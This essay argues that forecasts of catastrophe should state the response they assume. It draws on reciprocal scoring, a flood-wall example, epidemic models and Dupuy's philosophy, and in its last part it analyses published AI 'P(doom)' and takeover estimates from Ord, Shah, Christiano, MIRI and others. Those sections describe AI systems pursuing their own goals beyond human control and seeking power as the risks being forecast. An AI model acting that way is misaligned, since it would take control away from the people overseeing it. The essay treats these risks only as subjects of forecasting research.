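Lee and colleagues tried two changes to a game, turning a civilisation into a republic and giving it 500 gold. They tested nine AI models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. On average, every model's forecasts of the altered game were better with information about the change than without it, though the gains were modest.

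In another check, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 questions with an "if" clause that changed nothing. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.165, almost the same as its usual 0.169. When the clause described the change to a republic, the score rose to 0.360, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% to every question. The model was reacting to the change and not just to the word "if", but it predicted the consequences badly.

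Simulated worlds also supply many rare disasters. In a related analysis, an AI model gave levels that it thought a civilisation's treasury had a 10% chance of falling below. In the most distant turns, the treasury fell below them about half the time. Someone forecasting real financial collapses could make the same mistake for decades before anyone had enough cases to notice.

So far, each altered game has produced a single outcome. Lee and colleagues propose playing the same game many times with different random events, then comparing the forecast with how often the predicted outcome occurred. If a forecaster gave a civilisation a 60% chance of collapse without some reform, a thousand replays without it could show whether 60% was about right.

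They could show this only for Freeciv. The game's computer opponents follow fixed rules, so they do not change course in response to an alarming forecast, as a government might. Lee and colleagues warn that skill in the game may not carry over to worlds with adaptive, human-like opponents. Some of the skill seems to carry over to ordinary forecasting, since the models' rankings in the game had a correlation of 0.43 with their rankings on real-world questions. There is no useful comparison with people yet, because the ten volunteers in a small trial did no better than spreading their probabilities evenly would have. A good score in the game is therefore some reason to trust a forecaster's reasoning about interventions in general, but it cannot confirm a particular estimate of the risk from a pandemic or a war.

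### Scoring forecasters against each other

Reciprocal scoring doesn't need an outcome to score a forecast. Karger and colleagues recruit people with good forecasting records, divide them into two independent teams and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast, with larger prizes for closer predictions. A forecaster who expects the other team to work hard and look for the truth has no better strategy than to do the same. Unlike a refundable bet, this gives people a reason to think carefully about a treaty that governments will probably never sign.

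However, the reward depends on agreement, and people can agree without doing any work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick internet search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they would win the prize in each case. If they all know that one of them always does the serious modelling, and expect careful work to lead everyone to the same number, 500 million is the only answer that makes sense for the other two.

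Forecasters may also ignore good evidence if they think the other team has missed it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. A larger team does not help if everyone starts from the same mistaken assumption.

The researchers tested the method on questions whose answers would become known. In June 2021, 1,284 people made predictions for the end of that month about COVID-19 cases, oil prices, the weather and other matters. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy. Another competed to match the predictions of a panel of superforecasters, people who had excelled in an earlier forecasting tournament. A third group entered a prize draw in which accuracy made no difference.

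On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the third. On a measure that used the full range of each forecast, the people rewarded for actual accuracy did slightly better than those who had to match the panel. But the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on actual accuracy, so the people trying to match them could count on the panel to look for the right answer. If the question will never have an answer, neither team can be rewarded for actual accuracy, so the experiment supports the method less than it appears to.

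In August 2020 Karger and colleagues used reciprocal scoring on questions that nobody could settle. Two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted any of 11 policies or either of two combinations of them. The teams ranked the policies in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.83. Both expected a combination of compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths, more than 40,000 in 2020 according to their combined forecasts.

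Only the forecast that assumed no new policy could be compared with actual deaths. The forecasters' median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by 29 September. The two teams had independently made similar forecasts, and both were much too low.

The forecasters' ranking of the policies could still be right. Later studies supported parts of it, such as the low value of banning only large gatherings. The forecasters thought a stay-at-home order would be the most effective single policy, but several studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues point out that the order in their question was stricter than most real ones. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed.

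In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using reciprocal scoring for questions about threats to humanity's survival, including which measures would reduce them most. The method relies on choosing people with good records, but a good record may be a poor guide to who is right on such questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. Once 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, the researchers found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on those questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

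Good forecasters can also share a blind spot. On four measures of AI progress in the tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, while experts in the field gave 24.6%. If the organisers had used reciprocal scoring with a panel of superforecasters, a participant who gave those results a high probability would have lost money for disagreeing with the panel, even though the results occurred.

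## What a warning should state, and the case against requiring it

To grade a forecast after its condition has failed, people first have to know what the condition was. Journals, government agencies and forecasting platforms could therefore require anyone who publishes a warning of catastrophe to state the assumed response. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The probability of the catastrophe depends on how people respond.
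2. Readers cannot work out which response the author assumed.
3. If the author names no response, no outcome can count against the warning.
4. Naming the response, and saying how likely it is, makes the warning testable and shows what action would achieve.

### How well the premises hold

For most of the dangers people warn about, the risk depends on the response. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* gives the sun's eventual expansion as an exception, since no forecast will speed it up or slow it down. A forecaster may also think that nothing people are likely to do would change the risk. But that is itself a claim about the response, and an official deciding whether to spend money on prevention would want to know it.

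Readers can sometimes guess what response a warning assumes. An engineer who tells a council that its bridge will collapse doesn't need to add "unless you repair it". Guessing is harder when the author and the readers are strangers, and sometimes even the forecaster doesn't know what the forecast assumes. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026) points out that predictions of a new intervention's effects depend on assumptions about behaviour that modellers often leave unstated or cannot determine from the data. Other researchers may then inherit those assumptions. According to *A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball* (2021), a paper on energy scenarios, researchers often use the results of established scenarios as inputs to their own, which carries over any bias in those results.

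The third premise is too strong. "The town will flood by 2030" states no response, yet if the author meant it as a prediction, the town staying dry through 2030 counts against it. However, the author can decide afterwards that it was only a warning. This problem matters most for the largest catastrophes. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, reviewed forecasts of climate catastrophe and noted that people observe apocalyptic forecasts only when they fail. Judging such forecasts therefore depends heavily on why the predicted disasters did not happen.

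A forecast that names the response it assumes can be tested directly only if people respond that way. The probability given to the response is easier to check. If a forecaster makes many such forecasts, readers can see whether responses rated at 60% occurred about 60% of the time. Yet *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* says that scenario projections do not usually include the probability of their conditions. Modellers have a fair reason for this, since experts on disease may know little about politics, but they could give a wide range or borrow an estimate from political forecasters. Without any figure, readers can't tell whether a scenario is a realistic possibility or only a thought experiment.

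To show what action would achieve, the author also needs at least two figures, one with the action and one without, and both must use the interventional "if". The essay on self-defeating predictions adds that someone who publishes both can warn and forecast accurately at the same time.

The premises therefore support a slightly weaker rule than the original. People who publish a risk estimate should state what response they assume, unless it is obvious to their readers.

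### A checklist and a rewritten warning

Suppose a council's flood adviser writes, "Unless we act soon, the river will flood the town." With invented figures, a version that other people could check might read:

> If the council does not raise the whole river wall by one metre by the end of 2030, there is a 40% chance that floodwater will enter at least 500 homes between 2031 and 2050. If the council does raise it by then, the chance is 8%. Both figures are for the same river, with and without the higher wall, and assume that nobody builds other defences and that households keep buying pumps and flood barriers at the present rate. We think the council has a 70% chance of finishing the wall in time, and we do not expect its decision to reveal anything new about the river, so the overall risk is about 18%. In our model, the river rises to within half a metre of the top of the present wall about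 once every two years. If this happens no more than once from 2031 to 2040, our estimates are probably too high.

| What the author should state | In the rewritten warning |
|---|---|
| Who acts | The council |
| What they do | Raise the river wall |
| How much | One metre, along its whole length |
| By when | The end of 2030 |
| Whether private behaviour is included | Yes, households keep buying pumps and barriers at the present rate |
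| Which "if" is meant | Interventional: the same river with or without the higher wall |
| How likely the condition is | 70% that the council finishes the wall, 30% that it does not |
| What would count against the claim | No more than one near-flood in ten years |

The overall risk is (0.70 × 8%) + (0.30 × 40%) = 17.6%. This sum is valid only because the adviser expects the council's decision to provide no information about the river. If the council had a private survey, the adviser would need observational figures instead.

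The near-floods can test the model even if the council builds the wall, because a gauge upstream will record the river's level either way. If the model is right and near-floods occur independently, the adviser should expect five in ten years, with only about a 4% chance of one or none. Epidemic forecasters have no equivalent gauge, because the measures that prevent deaths also change how the disease spreads. They could instead predict something that can be observed before the measures begin, such as how fast cases will grow over the next two weeks.

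The new warning is many times longer than the old one, and few newspapers would print it in full. A shorter version could keep the most useful parts: "The risk of a major flood by 2050 is 40% without a higher wall and 8% with one, and the council will probably build it."

### Whether readers notice the condition

A stated condition does little good if news coverage drops it before the warning reaches the public, as several headlines about the CDC's Ebola projection did. International Business Times wrote that media accounts either omitted the agency's caveats or overshadowed them with more alarming talk. Experts may ignore conditions too. *A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball* argues that the disclaimers energy forecasters attach to their scenarios make no difference, because people treat the scenarios as predictions when they make decisions.

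The Ebola case suggests a partial remedy. The CDC published a second scenario in which the epidemic almost ended, but showed its total only in a chart, so journalists who quoted the 1.4 million cases had no equally convenient number to put beside it. If the CDC had printed both totals in one sentence, it would have been harder, though not impossible, to quote one without the other.

More numbers can also confuse people. Robert Cuffe, the BBC's head of statistics, says in *Disease transmission and control modelling at the science–policy interface* that "having multiple versions of the same number" does not in itself interest the public. He seems to have meant rival estimates of one quantity. The 40% and 8% are estimates of different quantities, but a hurried reader could easily mistake them for a disagreement between experts.

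A more specific problem is that people tend to judge an outcome less likely when they learn of several ways it could happen, each with its own probability. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* reports six experiments in which this came partly from a small share of participants who gave very low estimates. Some participants did not realise what the total probability was, and helping them understand the figures reduced the effect. The forecaster in the first section's table, who divided the risk between three responses, should therefore also print the total of 19.5%. The experiments concerned different pathways to an outcome, not different assumed responses, so they are only an indirect guide to how people read conditional warnings.

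### Whether an outright prediction persuades more people

Schubert's point about motives, from the first section, is also an objection to requiring conditions, because people who expect somebody to act may ignore a conditional warning but not an outright prediction. The essay on self-defeating predictions uses a similar idea to explain why climate scientists often sound more cautious in their papers than in popular media. It says they worry that allowing for society's response would defuse the concern that drives that response.

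But Schubert's point is a reason to publish the overall risk along with the conditional figures. The flood adviser can say, "Even though we expect the council to build the wall, the risk is 18%." If the overall risk is high, that statement is as forceful as an outright prediction. If the risk is low, an outright prediction of disaster would be false, and the objection becomes an argument for misleading people for their own good.

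There is some evidence that alarming messages raise support for using models to guide policy, at least for a while. Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner, professors of government at Cornell University, surveyed more than 6,000 American adults in five experiments in May and June 2020. According to the university's press release, *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020), messages that emphasized the most alarming projections and the consequences of inaction raised this support by 21%. One example of the style was an article in The Atlantic that called Georgia's reopening an "experiment in human sacrifice". Most of the gain came from people who knew less about science. The result concerns support for using models, not willingness to take precautions. Despite the press release's title, the immediate effect was positive, but Kreps and Kriner warn in their abstract that reversals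 in projections may later weaken the gain or even reduce trust in science.

Alarming forecasts may also spread more widely without qualifications. Rode and Fischbeck found that apocalyptic climate forecasts had a smaller presence online when they mentioned uncertainty, and that scientists mentioned it far more often than other people did. They suggest that the apparent media bias against scientists may be a bias against uncertainty.

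The results of a laboratory experiment are more favourable to stating probabilities. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) had American students play 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. The chance of a loss averaged 50% but changed every round. Some students were shown the chance, some received only advice on whether to pay, some received both, and some received neither. There were eight groups of thirty students, and protection cost 25 tokens in four groups and 75 in the other four.

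Paying 75 tokens makes sense only if the chance of a loss is above 75%. Students with no forecast should therefore always take the risk, and a warning is useful when it gets them to pay in rounds when the danger is unusually high. Overall, probabilities were better than advice at getting students to abandon their usual choice when they should, and advice was better at getting them to keep to it. Students trusted advice less after false alarms, which happen often even when the advice is sound. For example, if the chance of a loss is 80%, advice to pay is correct, but no loss follows one time in five.

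Giving both the probability and the advice captured most of the benefit of each. In a follow-up study, Bolton and Katok found little evidence that explaining how they had derived the advice could replace the probability. By analogy, flood advisers should put "40%" in the warning rather than in a technical appendix. But these students played for small sums and saw the result of every round, while people facing a catastrophe may never see even one result. Neither this experiment nor Kreps and Kriner's compared warnings that named an assumed response with warnings that left it out.

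### Jonas and Dupuy on prophecies of doom

Hans Jonas and Jean-Pierre Dupuy defend people who announce a disaster in order to prevent it. In a passage that Dupuy quotes, Jonas wrote that the prophecy of doom "is made to avert its coming". *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, describes the purpose of prediction for Jonas as practical rather than theoretical. Someone who holds this view could reply that a prophecy need not be testable to serve that purpose, just as a fire alarm need not measure the fire.

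Stating the assumed response would help with Jonas's main concern, which was how people treat the alarmist afterwards. People need evidence of what would have happened without the response before they can tell an alarmist who was right from one who invented the danger. They can look for that evidence only if they know which response each alarmist had in mind.

In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, Dupuy objects to conditional warnings themselves. He argues that people fail to act because they cannot believe in a catastrophe, even when they know it is coming. The philosopher Henri Bergson recalled that before Germany declared war on France in 1914, war had seemed both probable and impossible. A conditional warning presents several possible futures, none of them real yet, and Dupuy thinks people do not fear what they do not regard as real.

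Dupuy therefore proposes that people treat the future as fixed, imagine themselves after the catastrophe, and look back at the present from there. His model is French economic planning under Pierre Massé, which tried to give the country a picture of the future attractive and credible enough that people would make it come true. A prophet of doom needs a picture repulsive and credible enough that people will prevent it, but if they do, the future they treated as fixed never happens.

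Dupuy's solution is to add the words "barring an accident". Prevention succeeds with probability 1 − ε, and there is a small probability ε (epsilon) that it fails and the catastrophe happens. Because of ε, the catastrophe remains part of the future, so people keep fearing it and working to prevent it. If ε were zero, they would have nothing to fear, and the deterrent would stop working.

This looks very much like P(X | R) = ε in the notation of conditional forecasts, where R is a continuing effort at prevention. Dupuy would reject the translation because his fixed future has no branches, unlike a conditional forecast. But the practical advice is still to keep up the effort, because some risk remains even with it. Anyone who publishes a small ε should also say how much effort it assumes, or readers may conclude that they can relax.

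Dupuy also gives a reason for naming the response, citing an English researcher's observation that a community's willingness to recognise a risk seems to depend on how far it believes solutions exist. If this is right, the council will be more willing to recognise a 40% risk of flooding when the adviser adds that a higher wall would cut it to 8%.

Prophesying inevitable doom also works less well on people who have heard the argument for doing so, since they will privately add "unless we do something". But people may still trust a forecast when they can see it is meant to change their behaviour. Dupuy mentions radio traffic reports, which are obviously meant, though this is unstated, to keep drivers off the busiest roads. Drivers still trust them, probably because they can check the reports against the road every day, but they can't check a prediction of the end of civilisation in this way.

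### Too many responses, and conditions that never occur

Forecasters cannot list every possible response, but they can sort responses into three or four groups, including one for everything else, as long as the responses in each group lead to roughly the same risk. If "partial response" covers both a leaflet campaign that leaves the risk at 55% and a nearly finished wall that cuts it to 10%, an average of 20% describes neither, and the forecaster should split the group.

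Calculating the risk for each group takes substantial work. Hasan Guclu, a biostatistician at the University of Pittsburgh, told International Business Times that it is easier to predict a number by assuming that everything stays the same. This is a good reason to publish a no-action baseline when time is short, but the forecaster should still label it as one.

A more serious objection is that stating a condition can protect a claim from being proved wrong even better than leaving it unstated. Someone who says "if no government on Earth does anything, civilisation will collapse" can be confident that the condition will never hold. The forecaster in the first section's table gave no response a probability of 10%, so publishing only the figure for no response would leave a 90% chance of never being proved wrong. Publishing the figure for the likeliest response as well would cut that to 30%.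 If the forecaster published all three figures, one of the conditions would have to occur.

Even then, the result is direct evidence only about the figure for the response that occurred. The forecaster may have good reasons for saying 20% with a partial response but have made up the 60% for no response. Publishing figures for several responses prevents a forecaster from relying entirely on an impossible condition, but the most frightening figure still needs separate support, such as the record of near-floods.

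### What failed alarms cost

Forecasters who don't state what response they assume risk their credibility when the disaster does not come. In early 2015, when Ebola was spreading more slowly, Gerardo Chowell told International Business Times that experts might have trouble convincing the public and donors of the danger of diseases such as avian flu. *The role of models as a decision-making support tool* suggests that people may have become less willing to follow COVID-19 restrictions after models predicted a steep rise in illness that did not appear. Neither source measures the effect.

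*'Follow the science'* found in British and American survey data that trust in scientists was almost 1.9 points lower on an 11-point scale among people who strongly agreed that scientists had made faulty predictions about coronavirus infections. But people who already distrusted scientists may have been more likely to call the predictions faulty.

A randomised trial avoids this problem. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux and colleagues showed people a government announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine that sounded either certain or uncertain, then gave them information that conflicted with it. The two groups trusted the government's representative equally at first. Trust fell in both after the conflicting information, but it fell further among those who had read the certain version, leaving a gap of about a third of a standard deviation.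 The trial tested admissions of uncertainty, not stated conditions, but stating the response a warning assumes also lets people know in advance why the predicted outcome might not happen, so it may protect trust in a similar way.

Careful wording does not prevent all the harm a warning can do. *Weathering Climate Change* describes an experiment in which farmers used probabilistic weather forecasts to make decisions. Those who experienced false alarms did worse in later rounds and were willing to pay less for a real forecasting service. Kreps and Kriner found that emphasising uncertainty can also reduce trust in some contexts.

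Failing to warn can be worse than a false alarm. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* compares several volcanic crises. No eruption followed the evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean in 1976–77, yet people later judged the evacuation justified. The failures to warn before the eruptions of Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, Ontake in Japan and Whakaari in New Zealand drew lasting criticism. Officials should not delay an evacuation order while experts complete a checklist, and the order already specifies who should act, what they should do and when. People who write a report or survey that puts a probability on a catastrophe years away have time to complete the rest of the checklist.

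## What individual AI risk estimates assume about the response

Many AI researchers and executives have given a personal probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People in the field call this number P(doom). Few say what response to the risk they assume. Some state a different condition, that somebody builds a very advanced AI system.

### Building the technology and responding to it

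Suppose a researcher says, "If anyone builds superintelligence, there is a 30% chance that it will kill everyone." Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. The forecast is conditional on someone building it, but leaves out what governments and companies do to make the system safe or to stop anyone from building it.

Let B stand for somebody building the technology, and suppose the catastrophe X cannot happen otherwise. Then:

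P(X) = P(B) × P(X | B)

A response can lower either factor, as these invented figures show.

| Response | Chance that someone builds it | Chance of catastrophe if they do | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Treaty against building it | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Much more safety research | 80% | 10% | 8% |

The treaty cuts the overall risk by three-quarters, but the researcher's figure stays at 30% because it applies only if someone builds the AI. The figure might even rise, since people who broke a treaty could be more reckless than most. Safety research lowers the figure, but someone who hears only "30% if anyone builds it" cannot tell how much safety research the researcher assumed.

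Risk estimates can also differ only because people disagree about how soon the technology will arrive. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that a rapid acceleration in progress would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. If both thought such AI had a one-in-five chance of causing a catastrophe, Erdil would put the risk at about 4% and Kokotajlo at more than 10%.

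### Aird's database

In 2020 the researcher Michael Aird collected published estimates of existential risk in a spreadsheet. An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or a collapse or tyranny from which people never recover. The 20 May version has one sheet for estimates that Aird considered mainly unconditional and another for conditional ones.

Nine entries on the unconditional sheet are about AI. Their estimates range from 0.05%, by James Fodor, who considered only one route to catastrophe, to 50%, by Buck Shlegeris. None of the entries includes an assumed response, not even the entry for the philosopher Toby Ord, who does describe one in his book.

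The conditional sheet has four entries about AI.

| Estimate | Condition | Kind of condition |
|---|---|---|
| 18% that the long-run impact is extremely bad (average of a survey of experts) | Human-level machine intelligence exists at some point | Technology |
| About 20% that people lose control of their future (Ord) | Something more intelligent than humanity exists | Technology |
| About 70% that AI working against people causes an existential catastrophe (Rohin Shah) | AI's abilities jump suddenly | Technology |
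| About 10% that AI working against people causes an existential catastrophe (Shah) | Longtermists make no additional effort | Response |

Only the last estimate is conditional on a response. Longtermists give priority to humanity's long-term future, and many work on the dangers of AI.

Even which sheet an estimate belongs on can be unclear. The unconditional sheet lists Stuart Armstrong's estimate of the chance that humanity does not survive AI as "50, 40, or 33%". According to Aird's note, the 50% was for AI that is "actually superintelligent" and the 40% was for AI in general, so at least the 50% is conditional on the kind of AI. Aird warned that it is often hard to know "what other conditions are perhaps being assumed".

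Some people in the database estimated how much a response could matter. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, guessed in 2019 that the risk of failing to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that doing part of the safety work very well could recover about 5%. He called these numbers "very made up". Adam Gleave gave a 20–30% chance that people would solve the safety problem by default unless they were completely careless, and about a 10% chance that it was so hard that probably nothing would help. That leaves a 60–70% chance that the response could determine the outcome.

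Thirteen entries are too few to show how researchers in general stated their estimates. Several come from the same people, and Aird thought many of the estimators had probably seen one another's figures.

### Ord's one in six

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the total existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six, and the risk from "unaligned" AI at one in ten. These estimates allow for substantial efforts to reduce the risks as they grow. Ord explained that estimates of future risks often assume business as usual, with concern and spending staying at today's levels. His figures would have been "substantially higher" under that assumption, but he thought they would have overstated the real danger.

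Ord compared the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and he expected people to remove one before pulling the trigger. With two bullets in six chambers, the risk under business as usual is one in three, about double his estimate. He added that there might just be time to remove the last bullet too.

This comparison concerns the total risk, so it does not tell us what the one in ten for AI would become under business as usual. Ord's figures imply a chance of about 0.926 of surviving everything except AI (5/6 divided by 9/10), if the risks are independent. If a weaker response made only AI more dangerous, the risk from AI would have to reach 28% for the total to double:

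1 − (0.667 / 0.926) ≈ 0.28

If it made only the other dangers worse, the figure for AI would stay at 10%.

It is also unclear whether Ord's one-in-six estimate is an unconditional forecast or an expected-response baseline. He called his figures best guesses "taking our responses into account", which suggests an average over possible responses. But he also wrote that people could reduce the risk further by doing better than he expected, which suggests he had one level of effort in mind. The two kinds of estimate can differ greatly, as they did for the weak dam.

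In an interview that Aird quotes, Ord got his 10% estimate for AI by multiplying a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that they then lose control of the future. He based the 50% partly on the views of experts and the public, and supported the 20% by pointing to how difficult alignment researchers were finding their work. He didn't mention governments in either explanation, so a reader cannot tell whether the 50% allows for a ban.

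*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* lists five dangers that Ord's category of "unaligned AI" might cover, including systems that seek power, systems that obey malicious people, and systems that destabilise nuclear strategy. Its author, Aird, could not tell which of them Ord had counted. Ord also warned that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low, a wider margin than the factor of two between the risk under business as usual and the risk under the response he expected.

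Ord gave no new probabilities in his February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He said that none of the old ones had moved very far and that the changes in AI had no clear direction overall. He thought the race between large technology companies had made AI more dangerous, while better governance had made it less so. If his original estimate already included a serious response, better governance should lower it only where governments did more than he had expected. He may have thought they did, since he called the change in official attitudes "an amazing shift".

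For climate change, Ord distinguished between risk that had fallen because people cut emissions and risk that looked lower because scientists had learned more about the climate. He did not make the same distinction for AI risk, though it would have shown how much of the change came from the response. One development he found reassuring was that language models were not inherently agents, but this is less reassuring now that companies widely use them as agents.

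### Shah's two figures

In 2019 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, put the risk from misaligned AI at about 10% if longtermists made no additional effort, and at about 5% overall, given the response he expected. He later raised both figures after becoming more pessimistic about a sudden jump in AI's abilities. When someone asked what more effort might achieve, he gave rough guesses for that too.

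| Effort by longtermists | First estimate | After the 2020 revision |
|---|---|---|
| No additional effort | 10% | 15% |
| The effort Shah expected | 5% | 9% |
| Surprisingly large effort | 3–4% | not given |
| Very successful effort | 0.1% | not given |

Before the revision, the expected effort removed five percentage points of risk, or half of it. Afterwards it removed six points, which was only 40% of the risk. Shah doubted that simply adding more effort would help much, because he expected diminishing returns. He also said that the 5% was very made up and that his other guesses were anchored on the 10%.

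Shah's 10% assumes that companies, governments and other researchers still take care. He expected many groups, not only longtermists, to argue for caution over any decision as important as building powerful AI. The condition is therefore much narrower than "if nobody acts", and the estimate is not comparable with Ord's business as usual. Aird was unsure whether Shah meant no additional effort by longtermists or no effort at all.

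### Christiano's warning of November 2026

In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) reported for Forbes Australia that Christiano, who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The article gives no probability and does not state what response the warning assumes.

According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and neither an ordinary person nor even the American president could stop them. He thought a takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow development and so lower the risk, but said it would still be exceptionally high.

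Christiano gave a second pair of figures on a podcast, speaking as a private citizen (transcript in Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk of a takeover over the next year at closer to 10% than 1%, and at "significantly more" than 10% if developers go full speed ahead without precautions that would significantly slow them down. The first figure therefore seems to include some chance that developers slow down.

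These statements do not reveal how likely Christiano thinks a slowdown is, or how much it would help. Suppose he put the one-year risk at 20% at full speed and 5% with a slowdown, and thought full speed had a one-in-three chance:

(1/3 × 20%) + (2/3 × 5%) = 10%

A risk of 13% at full speed and 4% with a slowdown also gives 10% overall if the chance of full speed is two in three. A slowdown would then prevent nine percentage points of risk, compared with 15 in the first case. Christiano also gave perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. If only superintelligence could take over, the full-speed risk for that year is between 10% and about 33%.

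The coin flip and the 10%, given within a week of each other, cover different periods and assume different responses, so they don't show a change of mind. Christiano's 2019 figure was also 10%, but it was for a loss in the expected value of the whole future, not for a takeover in a single year.

Coverage of these remarks simplified them in several ways:

- Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, gave both one-year figures in the article, but the headline had room for only one.
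- Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, kept the condition on the coin flip, that people press ahead as fast as they can, but left out the three-year deadline in the opening summary.
- Christiano told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason that most people in the room would die. The headline in Newsweek, by Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, applied this to the reader. Wells's subheading was that AI "will probably kill most of us", which is a stronger claim, because the most likely cause of death can still have a probability well below 50%.

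### Other statements from 2025 and 2026

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, is among the most pessimistic groups. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, 2025) describes human extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". This states a technology condition and part of a response condition, because it assumes that safety methods do not greatly improve. The paper adds that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert the catastrophe.

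The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a simpler claim, conditional only on someone building superintelligence. This makes sense for people who think the main hope is to stop anyone from building it, because the response they want would make the condition false. Turning the claim into a P(doom) causes problems when the condition is dropped. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) lists Yudkowsky's figure as more than 95%, with no condition. If he meant 95% if somebody builds superintelligence, and also gave governments a 30% chance of preventing that, his overall figure would be about 67%.

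Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at more than 10% "within the next decade". CBS News' headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, left out the time frame. Shendruk quoted it correctly but then restated it as 2030, about six years too early.

Two other researchers gave higher figures in October 2026. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a TIME essay in which Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, put the chance that superintelligent AI will kill all humans at roughly 50%. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) reports that Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, gave a one-in-three chance of AI killing humanity within ten years and said, "It depends on what we do next."

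*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), an Axios round-up, includes people with lower estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave 10–20%, but said anyone who gives such probabilities is making a wild guess. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, gave no number but thought doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

| Speaker | Outcome and estimate | Deadline | Technology condition | Assumed response |
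|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI researchers, August 2025 | Extinction is the expected outcome | None | Researchers build superintelligence | Safety methods stay close to today's |
| Hinton, August 2026 | P(doom) of 10–20% | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| LeCun, quoted in September 2026 | P(doom) much lower than the risk of nuclear holocaust | None reported | None reported | None reported |
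| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans, more than 10% | Ten years | None | None |
| Irving, October 2026 | Superintelligent AI kills all humans, about 50% | None reported | Unclear | None reported |
| Turner, October 2026 | AI kills humanity, one in three | Ten years | None reported | None specified |
| Christiano, lecture, November 2026 | AI takeover, about 50% | Three years | None | Development continues as fast as possible |
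| Christiano, podcast, November 2026 | AI takeover, about 10% | One year | None | Seems to average over possible responses |
| Christiano, podcast, November 2026 | AI takeover, significantly more than 10% | One year | None | Developers take no precautions that would slow them much |

It is unclear whether Irving's 50% chance that "superintelligent AI will kill all humans" is the overall risk or the risk if somebody builds superintelligent AI. Irving and Turner both said the outcome depends on what people do, and both called for a pause or slowdown. Neither article gives a second figure for the risk if companies took that advice.

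Only the MIRI researchers and Christiano named a specific response. But seven speakers, counting the MIRI researchers as one, are a small and selective sample. All of them are prominent, and the press is more likely to report an alarming number than a researcher's refusal to give one. Only the MIRI essay and the podcast transcript present the speakers' arguments at length in their own words. The other statements come from posts, summaries and news articles that may have left out a condition, as Field's did. The table therefore cannot show how often AI researchers in general state the response they assume, or what they privately expect.

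### Criticism of P(doom)

The term P(doom) doesn't specify what counts as doom or what response is assumed. Scribner points out that some people use "doom" only for human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Shendruk's list gives Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, a P(doom) of more than 0%, which is compatible with almost any belief about the danger or the response.

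Shendruk mainly objects that nobody has data from which to calculate P(doom). Weather forecasters can rely on physics and long records, but AI has never caused an extinction. She calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and quotes the academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI risk forecasters have no special knowledge that makes their hunches more credible than anyone else's. She also thinks that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as fraud and blackmail with fabricated images.

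Stating the assumed response would not answer this objection, because Shah's 10% is no better supported by data than his 5%. But readers need both numbers to see that he thought additional effort could remove about half of the risk. A critic can then examine why he expected that effort to work, which may be easier than examining the probability of extinction.

### Defences of a single number

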